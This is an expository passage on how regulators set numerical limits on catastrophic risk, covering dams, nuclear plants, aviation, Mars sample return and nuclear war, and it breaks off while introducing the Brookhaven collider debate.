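The 1 in 10,000 figure comes partly from British, Australian and Canadian guidelines and partly from the bureau's own record. By 1976, when its Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed, the bureau had had one failure in about 10,300 dam-years, and it wanted to do better in future. With only one failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,200 (a 90% interval). But surveys of American and other dams in the 1980s and 1990s found rates similar to the bureau's, from 0.8 to 2.6 failures per 10,000 dam-years. If each of the bureau's 360 structures exactly met the guideline and failures were independent, one would fail every 28 years on average.

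In 2022 the bureau added a simpler justification. An average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying from any cause in a given year, 90 times the guideline. But old people account for most of that average. Among American children aged 5 to 14, about 13 in 100,000 die each year, so a dam at the guideline would nearly double a child's risk if every failure killed everyone below it. In practice the added risk is usually much smaller, because dam failures have typically killed only a few per cent of the people in the flooded area.

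### Very large death tolls

For a toll above 1,000, an expected loss of 0.001 deaths a year would require an annual failure probability below 1 in a million, but the bureau's guideline goes no lower than 1 in a million. A dam whose failure would kill 50,000 people meets the guideline at that probability, although its expected loss is 0.05 deaths a year, 50 times the figure for smaller tolls.

An earlier version of the guidelines had no such cut-off, so engineers had to extrapolate flood and earthquake records to events so rare that the bureau considered the results unreliable. The bureau also argues that a dam with a failure probability below 1 in a million should not compete for repair money with dams that are far more likely to fail and easier to fix. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams introduced a similar cut-off in 1994. In 2003 it raised the cut-off to 1 in 100,000, which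 it described as the lowest risk anyone could realistically assure.

These reasons concern what engineers can calculate and what the bureau can afford. They don't show that a one-in-a-million chance of 50,000 deaths is acceptable, and the bureau makes no claim about what risk society should accept. It expects its staff to look for any practicable improvement, even at dams that meet the guidelines, and to look harder as the possible death toll rises.

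The bureau introduced its guidelines in 1997 with a warning not to treat them as rigid criteria. As the staff changed, it gradually began to treat them that way, recommending action whenever an estimate was above the guideline and ranking dams by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. Since 2011 it has required a written argument for each decision. A team may leave a dam alone when its estimate is above the guideline, or recommend repairs when the estimate is below it, if the condition of the dam and the quality of the evidence justify this.

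Both guidelines also do not cover some costly accidents. In 2017, a damaged spillway at Oroville Dam, a California dam that the bureau does not own, forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate and cost over $1 billion to rebuild. The dam did not breach, so such an accident would not count as a failure under the first guideline, and the second covers only deaths. The bureau now assesses such incidents separately, without a numerical limit.

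### The American nuclear safety goals

The safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986 limit the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. A nearby resident's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The NRC put those background risks at about 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000 a year, so the goals limit the annual risk to about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

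NRC staff use limits on core damage and large early releases as surrogates for these goals. They justified the limits with the chance that a nearby resident would die after a severe accident, taking high values from the 1990 study of the Surry plant:

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate limit, per year | Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Core damage, 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a nearby resident dies as a result | 3% | 0.4% |
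| Resulting risk, per year | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |
| Safety goal, per year | 5 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million |

The cancer calculation assumes that the containment always fails, which leaves a wide margin. The core damage frequency in the NRC's new Level 3 study, 1.25 in 10,000, is slightly above the surrogate limit. Multiplied by the same 0.4%, it would give a cancer risk of 5 in 10 million, a quarter of the goal, so a plant can exceed the surrogate limit and still meet the goal.

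In 1996 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental goal (NRC, 1998). That would have limited the frequency of core damage even at a plant with a very strong containment, much as the bureau limits the chance of failure even for dams with few people below them.

The 1986 policy that set the goals was not a regulation, although it influenced regulatory decisions such as whether to require changes at existing plants, according to Travers's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Part 53, a new and optional set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The new rules refer to the health goals but don't make them binding. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part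 53* objects that this leaves the rules without a clear definition of "safe enough".

Under Part 53, companies propose their own measures of total risk and their own targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The rule allows this partly because the surrogates were designed for ordinary light-water reactors, and "core damage" has no obvious meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. Part 53 does set a binding limit on severity. For the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, the limit is a dose of 25 rem near the site, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The numerical safety goals still guide the NRC's judgement, and a company may use them to justify its own targets.

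### The British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks, divides an individual's annual risk of death into three bands. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty is part of British safety law, while the figures are guidance.

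An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure would lower the annual risk to 1,000 neighbours from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 each. It would prevent 0.03 deaths a year, or 0.9 over 30 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.8 million. The operator would have to adopt the measure if it cost £1 million, and probably if it cost £3 million, but not if it cost £50 million. The law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

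The bands limit a person's annual chance of dying, which is the annual failure probability multiplied by the chance that the failure kills them. A factory that failed once in 1,000 years could stay within the upper limit if fewer than one failure in ten would kill any given neighbour. The Bureau of Reclamation makes no such allowance, because it assumes the most exposed person is always in the path of the flood.

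A limit on individual risk also does not depend on how many people are exposed. The executive therefore added a criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

### Aircraft and nuclear launches

Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and limit the probability of each class. In American and European guidance for airliners, a "major" failure condition, which noticeably reduces safety margins, must be rarer than 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" condition, which could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would usually destroy the aircraft. Regulators also don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is.

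Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of that total. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would therefore crash from system faults five times as often as the regulators intended.

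The United States applied a similar scheme to launches of spacecraft carrying nuclear material, such as the plutonium that powers some probes. A presidential memorandum of August 2019 limited the probability, per mission rather than per year, that an accident would expose any member of the public to a given dose of radiation. The limit was 1 in 100 for doses between 0.025 and 5 rem, 1 in 10,000 for doses between 5 and 25 rem, and 1 in 100,000 for higher doses.

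Who could approve a launch under the memorandum also depended on probability. If the chance of a dose above 25 rem was at least 1 in a million, the White House decided. The head of the responsible agency could decide on many less dangerous launches. A president can amend or revoke such a memorandum without Congress, so these limits are less secure than limits set by law.

### How do the designs differ?

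The bureau's life-loss guideline limits the product of probability and deaths. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which also owns dams, compares an exceedance curve with a sloping line. In a common version of the line, accidents that kill at least N people may happen at most 0.001/N times a year, so the limit is once in 10,000 years for ten or more deaths and once in 100,000 years for 100 or more.

This looks like the same limit as 0.001 expected deaths a year, but it is looser. Accidents with at least N deaths add at least N times their frequency to the expected loss. If the total is no more than 0.001, their frequency cannot exceed 0.001/N, so every dam that meets the product limit also meets the line. The reverse is not true. The expected loss is the sum of the exceedance frequencies for one death, two deaths, three deaths and so on. For a dam whose curve followed the line exactly up to 1,000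 deaths and then stopped, it would be

0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075 deaths a year

This is 7.5 times the product limit.

Each design also requires different information about severity. A product limit requires the mean death toll, with the problems that a heavy tail brings, while an exceedance line does not. A ceiling on a severity class requires only the class that a failure belongs to. This works well for airliners, because the number of people on board limits most of the harm, but it treats the loss of 50 passengers and the loss of 500 alike.

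A limit on a surrogate such as core damage is the easiest to check, because it requires no new estimate of severity as long as the link between the surrogate and harm is still valid.

### Should limits be stricter for large accidents?

The Netherlands adopted a steeper line for its chemical industry, on which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less frequent. The Dutch line allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million. For accidents with 50 or more deaths, the limit is once in 5,000 years under the British criterion, once in 50,000 on the sloping line for dams, and once in 2.5 million on the Dutch line. The British figure is only the level above which the risk is intolerable, and operators must still do everything reasonably practicable to reduce risks below it.

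The Bureau of Reclamation's sloping guideline counts every death equally up to 1,000 deaths, allowing one accident with 100 deaths in the same time as ten accidents with 10 deaths each. Above 1,000 deaths, where the guideline stops falling, it is more lenient per death. In 2011 the bureau defended the slope by arguing that society is especially averse to large accidents, although the slope does not express such an aversion. It pointed out that more than 100 people may die on American roads in a day with little notice, while an air crash that killed as many would be international news. But news coverage is weak evidence of how people would choose to spend money on safety after thinking about it.

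A better argument for a stricter limit is that the harm from a disaster can grow faster than its death toll. A flood that kills half a town may overwhelm the hospitals and leave the survivors without neighbours, jobs or a local government. Ten smaller floods in different places might kill as many people without destroying any community.

The argument against stricter limits for larger accidents is that they can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose a government can afford to remove only one of two hazards. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, and the second a 1 in 10 chance of killing two. Removing the first would save 10 lives per century on average, and removing the second would save 20. If the government gives large accidents extra weight by raising the death toll to the power 1.2, the first hazard scores 0.25 and the second 0.23. It would then remove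 the first, and on average 10 more people would die per century than if it had removed the second.

Analysts can avoid part of this dispute by counting the other harms of a large disaster separately, such as lost homes and overwhelmed hospitals. Other people can then see why more is spent on the first hazard and check whether those harms justify 10 additional deaths. A steep line applies the same penalty to every large accident, whether or not it destroys a community. As the death toll rises, its limits also soon become too low for anyone to verify. For 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line requires a probability of less than 1 in a billion a year, a thousand times below the level at which the bureau stops trusting its own estimates.

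## What limit is set when severity cannot be estimated?

Nobody knows whether there is life on Mars, or what a Martian microbe would do on Earth. A mission that brings back Martian rock therefore can't use limits based on deaths, as dam owners do. European rules instead limit the probability of a material release, the escape of radioactive or biological material from containment. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, quotes the requirement. Over the first 100 years after launch from Mars, there must be at most a one-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more across gets into Earth's environment. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

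This is a probability-only limit, which caps the probability of a failure event without estimating its severity. It covers the whole century. Spread evenly, it would be 1 in 100 million a year, but much of the danger probably comes when the capsule lands and while laboratories hold the samples.

This rule may not bind the first mission to bring samples back. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* reports that in January 2026 the US Congress withdrew support for the existing American sample return programme, planned jointly with Europe. China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031 (Werner, 2026, *China Plans To Return Samples From Mars In 2031*). The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires its parties to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but sets no numerical limit.

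### Why does the European rule leave out harm?

The rule comes from a review by 12 specialists whom the European Science Foundation, an association of research funders, brought together in 2011 at the request of the European Space Agency (ESA). An earlier rule from the late 1990s set the same probability but applied only to particles of at least 0.2 micrometres. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) compares that earlier rule with Kaplan and Garrick's three parts of a risk. The earlier rule includes a scenario, the escape of a particle, and a probability, but no consequences. The specialists also left consequences out of the new rule. They called the probability that nothing escapes the "level of assurance" so that readers would not mistake the limit for an acceptable level of risk.

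An escaped particle does harm only if it carries something alive, or something like a virus, that can survive, multiply and spread on Earth, and that organism then causes disease or pushes out native species. The group thought engineers could use the spacecraft's design and the conditions it would meet, such as a hard landing or a hit from a tiny meteoroid, to calculate the chance that a particle escapes. They had no comparable data for the steps after escape.

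To show what data it lacked, the group looked at a risk study for a high-security laboratory in Boston. In that study's simulations, a single undetected SARS infection had about a 9% chance of starting an outbreak of 100 or more cases. Such a model requires the disease's incubation period, the number of people each patient infects and the share of them who die. The group could not supply any of these figures for a Martian organism.

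Biologists have some reasons to expect little harm. The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) argued that microbes need special adaptations to infect a host, and that nothing would have led Martian microbes to evolve them. They would also have to compete for food with microbes that have adapted to Earth over millions of years. The council judged the risk low but not zero, and recommended containing the samples as though they were hazardous. The European Science Foundation group agreed that the risk was low, but described this as a consensus of expert belief that could not be turned into a frequency. In *Mars sample return campaign*, McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), a team from NASA and ESA, also call the risk low but not zero, and leave the extent of the potential hazard undefined.

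The limit therefore covers only the first factor in this product:

probability of harm = probability of release × probability of harm if there is a release

If the second factor is 1 in 10,000, a mission exactly at the limit has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing harm. If it is 1 in 10, the chance is 1 in 10 million. The group called its limit a "reduction factor" because it makes an unknown risk a million times smaller, though the size of the remaining risk is still unknown.

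The chance of release is also harder to calculate than this division suggests. The group thought a release would most likely come from human error or a deliberate act after the samples reached the laboratory. It had not been asked to study human factors, and no one can calculate from a container's design data how often someone will mishandle it. A one-in-a-million estimate is more credible for the spacecraft than for a laboratory that keeps the samples for decades.

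The choice of particle size also involves some judgement about severity. The group lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres because biologists had found bacteria smaller than they had thought possible, and because it wanted to cover viruses and gene transfer agents (virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes). The smallest known virus measures 0.017 micrometres. The group considered the release of particles below the new threshold acceptable because they were unlikely to contain any organism. It would tolerate the release of a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres if independent experts agreed that the mission could do no better at reasonable cost.

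The group said that the release of a particle larger than 0.05 micrometres was unacceptable under any circumstance. Taken literally, this sets a probability limit of zero, which no container can meet. In practice, the one-in-a-million limit has to cover these larger particles too, and the stricter wording means only that designers must not plan on letting one escape.

### Where did one in a million come from?

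A 1999 letter classifying the planned mission set the original figure. According to the European Science Foundation, the intention was to start from a level that governments and the public already accepted. The level also had to be strict enough to show how containment would affect the mission's design and cost.

The foundation's report traces the figure of one in a million to a 1973 notice in the US Federal Register, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". The Food and Drug Administration used it as a limit on a person's lifetime risk of cancer from residues in food, apparently without consulting many experts. Other regulators then adopted the figure, in some rules as a limit on the lifetime risk of cancer and in others as a limit on the annual risk of death. Over an 80-year life, the annual limit allows about 80 times as much risk as the lifetime limit.

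These rules protect individuals from harms that regulators can describe. The group therefore also looked for limits on events with less certain consequences, according to the summary of its work in *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* (Walter, Rettberg and colleagues, 2013). The closest parallel was the standard for surgical instruments and injected drugs, which allows a one-in-a-million chance that a living microbe, dangerous or harmless, remains on an item after sterilisation. But American health officials describe the choice of that figure as "strictly arbitrary", so the standard is not an independent reason to choose one in a million.

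The consequences also differ in scale, since a hospital instrument that isn't sterile mainly harms one patient, while a Martian organism could in principle affect everyone. If a release were certain to cause the worst case, the death of all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of release would amount to 8,000 expected deaths. To bring that below one, the probability that a release causes this harm would have to be less than 1 in 8,000. Experts who call the risk low may well believe the probability is that small, but the 2012 group gave no such figure.

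In 2023 an ESA safety panel asked for a new review. Stoll reports that the reviewers kept both the probability and the particle size in 2025. They described one in a million as "a practical convention" and recommended research on whether the recent pandemic had changed what people consider acceptable. They also recommended re-evaluating the limit immediately if a mission confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples came back.

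The reviewers thought the samples NASA and ESA planned to return were less risky than material from deeper underground, because the missions could not drill down to material shielded from radiation, where life would be more likely to survive. The reviewers still did not relax the limit, and evidence of safety has so far never loosened it, although evidence of danger could tighten it. This is a reasonable precaution when the evidence is weak, but it means that the limit is not based on any estimate of harm.

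NASA accepts a release probability below one in a million for each phase of a mission, but does not require it, according to *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* (Clement, 2025). A mission with four phases, each just below that level, could have nearly four times the total release probability that Europe allows.

Clement's team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which worked on the American part of the mission, concluded that it could not apply a probabilistic standard with high certainty to every phase. It proposed three standards instead. The team aimed for a probability such as 1 in 100 million where analysis alone was enough, as with stray dust on the spacecraft, leaving a wide margin for error. It planned to show by ordinary engineering methods that the container would survive selected extreme landings, each with a probability of about one in a million.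 It would use the best available technology for systems that could not meet either standard. The team planned to present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "this return is safe enough" into smaller claims that reviewers can check.

### Hellman's reason for leaving out severity

Hellman leaves out the severity of nuclear war because he thinks such a war is so clearly catastrophic that only a small annual probability could be acceptable, whatever the exact death toll.

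His argument still requires a lower bound on severity. If society would tolerate an expected loss of L deaths a year, and a war would kill at least S people, the highest acceptable annual probability of war is at most L/S. If L were as high as 10,000 and S were 100 million, the ceiling would be 0.01% a year. Hellman's estimate of about 1% is a hundred times higher, and the gap would be wider if the war killed more people. Even if we can estimate only a lower bound on the consequences, as Scouras believes, that bound and a rough probability are enough to identify an intolerable risk.

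To show that a risk is acceptable, an analyst needs an upper bound on severity, or some other reason to choose a particular probability. Hellman leaves the choice of probability open. He asks whether 0.01% a year would be acceptable, or 0.001%, and suggests collecting different people's answers into a range. He also suggests that the limit might fall over time, because an annual probability that is tolerable for a decade may be too high for a century. Even 0.1% a year adds up to nearly a 10% chance of war in 100 years.

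If Hellman's estimate is right, the choice among these figures makes little difference for now, since 1% exceeds all of them. It would matter if governments reduced the probability to 0.005%, which is below a limit of 0.01% but would need a further fivefold cut to meet a limit of 0.001%.

A risk may be intolerable and still be smaller than the risk of any alternative. Hellman quotes James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, who said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Someone who believes that giving up the deterrent would make a catastrophic war more likely can accept the present risk without thinking it small. Hellman's argument gives governments a strong reason to look for a safer policy, but it doesn't show that any particular policy would be safer.

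### Acceptable rates of accidental nuclear explosions

In the 1950s the US military tried to work out how low the probability of one of its own nuclear weapons exploding by accident had to be. An Army office studied the question in 1955, and a 1957 military report used its results. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the 1957 report and passed it to Hellman. Neither of them had the 1955 study, so Hellman reconstructed the method from the 1957 report in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*.

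The Army's analysts listed major American disasters of the previous 50 years, such as earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. They matched each disaster to the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property, then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. Because the country had survived these disasters, they inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

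| Size of explosion, in tonnes of TNT | Acceptable accidents per year in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

Together, these rates allow 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or about one every 17 years. Most would be small by the standards of nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, falls in the fourth row.

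Hellman found that lowering the acceptable rate in proportion to the area an explosion destroys reproduces the table to within a factor of about 2.5. That area grows with the two-thirds power of the explosion's size, so an explosion ten times as large destroys about 4.6 times the area. If the acceptable rate falls by the same factor, the expected damage stays about the same from one row to the next.

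The 1957 report itself called the figures debatable. It predicted that people would see a flood as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists, and that the political reaction might restrict weapons programmes. There is also little evidence for the figures at the top of the table. A 50-year record is too short to show that a disaster happens once in 100,000 years, so the Army must have extended its curve far beyond the disasters it had counted.

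Hellman then extended the method to nuclear war. He inferred that the Army meant to allow as many expected deaths a year from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters, which he put at about 500 Americans a year. If an all-out war would kill 100 million Americans, the acceptable annual probability is 500 divided by 100 million, or 1 in 200,000. This is about 2,000 times lower than his estimate of the actual probability. In a short article for the Federation of American Scientists, he describes the equal-deaths rule as a requirement of the 1957 report, but in his longer analysis he notes that the report never states it.

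The rule also fits the table badly. If accidents with the largest bombs are allowed to cause 500 expected deaths a year, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, each explosion would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of all Americans at the time. Hellman calls this figure ridiculously high and suspects sloppy work. The Army may instead have matched the frequency of disasters of each size, so that the largest bombs would account for only a small part of the 500 deaths. If such a bomb would kill 500,000 people, the table allows five expected deaths a year from bombs of that size. The same allowance for a war that killed 100 million would give a limit of 1 in 20 million a year, a hundred times stricter than Hellman's.

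Hellman says he does not necessarily accept the idea behind the calculation. The calculation is mainly useful as a comparison, because an annual probability of nuclear war anywhere near 1% would be unacceptable even under a method that allowed an accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years.

### Why does the limit fall to zero?

Hellman's calculation divides a tolerable loss by the severity. If his 500 deaths a year stay fixed, the limit falls as the death toll rises:

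| Deaths if the event happens | Highest acceptable annual probability |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| 8 trillion, counting people who would have lived later | 1 in 16 billion |
| Infinite loss | 0 |

For an infinite loss, the limit on its annual probability is zero, and no activity can meet it. Any large gathering has some tiny chance of spreading a new and terrible disease, and so does a vaccine laboratory. Closing the laboratory also carries some risk, because a vaccine it would have made might have stopped a catastrophe. A limit of zero therefore forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, and can't be used to choose between them.

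The European Science Foundation group met a version of this problem when it considered the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protection against it. In its strictest form, the principle requires anyone who proposes an activity with uncertain but significant potential harm to show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Nobody can show this for Martian samples, so the group concluded that applying this form would mean cancelling the mission. A milder form keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm, but nobody can determine that level for Martian organisms because none have been observed.

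An analyst can avoid a limit of zero by capping the severity, for example at the eight billion people now alive. The limit then depends heavily on whom the analyst counts, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. The analyst can also stop lowering the limit at some point, as the Bureau of Reclamation does at 1 in a million for dams. Either the cap or the minimum has to be chosen on other grounds, because dividing by severity doesn't produce it.

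### Can natural risks provide the number?

A new activity might seem acceptable if it added much less to the chance of catastrophe than people already face from nature, but that limit depends on which natural event is used for comparison. The European Science Foundation group listed influenza pandemics, which happen about every 27 years, and urban strikes by asteroids like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, which happen about once in 100,000 years. The second event is almost 4,000 times rarer than the first. To choose between them, an analyst must know roughly how bad the new event would be, and nobody knows that for a Martian organism.

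If the worst case is human extinction, the comparison is easier to choose. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three puts the natural extinction rate below about 1 in 100,000 a year. The reservation about survivors applies fully to this bound. Even if the bound is correct, an activity that matched the natural rate would double the danger, and ten such activities would make it eleven times as high. People have no choice about the natural risk but can refuse to add to it, and the group gave a similar reason for setting stricter limits on human activities.

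Mars offers a more direct comparison, since Martian meteorites already fall to Earth. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* points out that if Martian microbes exist, they have been arriving this way for billions of years. This argument doesn't require an estimate of severity, because a returned sample would pose the same hazard as the meteorites. If Earth has already received many living Martian microbes without disaster, a small returned sample should add little risk.

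However, a sealed sample tube might carry organisms that no meteorite could, because it protects its contents and arrives much sooner. An asteroid impact blasts a meteorite off Mars, and the meteorite then usually spends a very long time exposed to radiation in space. The same article still supports keeping the rules on returned samples, because we don't know whether the samples would be dangerous if Mars has life.

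### The lowest achievable risk

If no source gives a convincing estimate of severity, a regulator can require operators to make the risk as low as they reasonably can. Radiation protection has long worked this way, but it relies on a known relationship between dose and harm to judge when a further reduction is worth its cost. For Mars, the European Science Foundation group preferred a pollution-control rule that requires the best available technique for preventing a release and needs no estimate of the damage. *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (Whetsel, Levine and colleagues, 2025) confirms that containment of unsterilised material has remained central to NASA's and ESA's planning.

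Engineers can always act on a rule of this kind, and it becomes stricter as technology improves. But it cannot forbid an activity whose lowest achievable risk is still too high. If the best container had a 10% chance of leaking, a mission that used it would still comply. The group saw this problem and also kept the one-in-a-million ceiling. If existing technology could not meet the ceiling, the mission would have to wait until someone developed better technology.

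Whether a technology counts as "available" also depends on the budget and on what the rocket can carry. NASA's definition of the best available technology, as Clement quotes it, includes launch mass among other factors. A safer container might therefore be too heavy to count as available, so choosing the technology partly involves deciding how much safety is worth.

A conventional ceiling is a sensible addition, even if its origin is arbitrary, because a regulator can fix it before the design exists. Engineers then cannot lower the standard to suit what they have built. But a ceiling usually applies to one activity at a time, so it does not limit the combined risk from many. If 10,000 separate projects each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total chance would be about 1%.

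### Comparison with benefits

Most decisions about risk also consider what people gain. The European Science Foundation report gives the example of the insecticide DDT. An international treaty restricts DDT because it harms people and wildlife, but still allows its use against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Regulators could weigh the lives saved against the damage because they had evidence about both.

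For Martian samples, the benefit is mainly scientific knowledge, and the harm is unknown. If the possible harm is infinite, no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The risk may also fall on people who don't benefit, since a release could affect countries that had no part in the mission. The group therefore recommended international discussions of the ethical issues, open to every country. Such discussions can make the decision fairer, but they do not produce a numerical limit.

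A comparison is easier when the benefit is a lower probability of the same catastrophe. If one policy carries a 1% annual chance of nuclear war and another carries 0.5%, and the war would be equally bad under both, the second is better whatever the death toll. Hellman relies on this when he says that a change in policy might be dangerous if the present annual probability of war were 0.0001%, but highly desirable if it were 1%.

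### Infinite losses on both sides

Both returning samples from Mars and leaving them there might cause a catastrophe. The European Science Foundation report notes that many consider a sample return essential before people travel to Mars. Without it, astronauts might bring home a dangerous organism that scientists could have found earlier in a small, sealed sample. If the loss is infinite in both cases, the two choices have the same infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot help anyone decide between them.

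An obvious repair gives absurd weight to tiny differences in probability. It requires choosing the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and considering everything else only if the two probabilities are equal. Suppose a measure would certainly kill a million people and would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The rule would require this measure, even though it would save only 0.008 lives on average if extinction counts as eight billion deaths.

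The rule also depends on differences that nobody can measure. If the chance of a catastrophe were 3 in a trillion with the samples and 4 in a trillion without them, the rule would require the mission, but it would forbid the mission if the two figures were swapped. Anyone can also change the ranking by thinking of another unlikely way one of the options might lead to disaster.

Many people would therefore ignore probabilities below some threshold, or mechanisms for which there is no evidence. A threshold avoids the absurd results, but someone again has to choose the number, and risks that each fall below it can add up to a large one. With a threshold of one in a million, a government could approve 10,000 actions that each had a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total chance of about 0.5%. Applying the threshold to the whole programme would prevent this, if people could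 agree on which actions belong to it.

Before the 1980s, a rule of ignoring mechanisms without evidence would have left out nuclear winter. The rule is still more useful than treating every imaginable disaster equally, because it directs attention to probability estimates that research can change. For example, a mission that looked for life on Mars before any samples left the planet would give evidence about the danger of returning them and the danger to later astronauts.

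## How small a probability can evidence support?

A limit of one in a million, such as the European limit for Martian samples, is useful only if someone can show that a mission meets it. Some analysts claim far lower probabilities, like Fouchier's figure of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that readers should not take such figures at face value, because the argument behind them may contain a mistake.

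### The chance of a flawed argument

Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for "the safety argument is sound". The analyst calculates P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Everyone else needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether the argument is sound or not. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

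Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total probability. Adding the report's one in a billion hardly changes this, so the argument supports a probability of about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if a more refined calculation had lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

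Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could equally mean that the true probability is higher or lower. But when an estimate is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher, so a flaw probably means the estimate is too low. Correcting for possible flaws matters little for larger risks, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk barely changes it.

"Probing the Improbable" uses error rates in science and medicine to judge how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

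These figures are only a rough guide to safety reports. Many errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and physicists check a report about the end of the world more carefully than most papers. But journals retract only papers whose faults somebody has noticed. For a long argument, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable guess and may be too low.

Checking also finds some kinds of mistake more easily than others. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric, and a second team could have found that error. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong because nobody knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, and repeating his calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

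The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. Keeping the report's one in a billion and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw gives these results:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the analyst has to ask how likely the disaster would seem without the argument. This is easy for an activity like dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues point out that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For an experiment under conditions that physicists don't fully understand, people can defend any row of the table. The formula therefore shows that an estimate of one in a billion needs more support, but it doesn't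 provide a better estimate.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion was right, the overall probability would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract atomic nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow until it consumed the Earth. Most theorists thought this very unlikely, but their theory of such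 matter was incomplete, so physicists also looked for evidence in nature.

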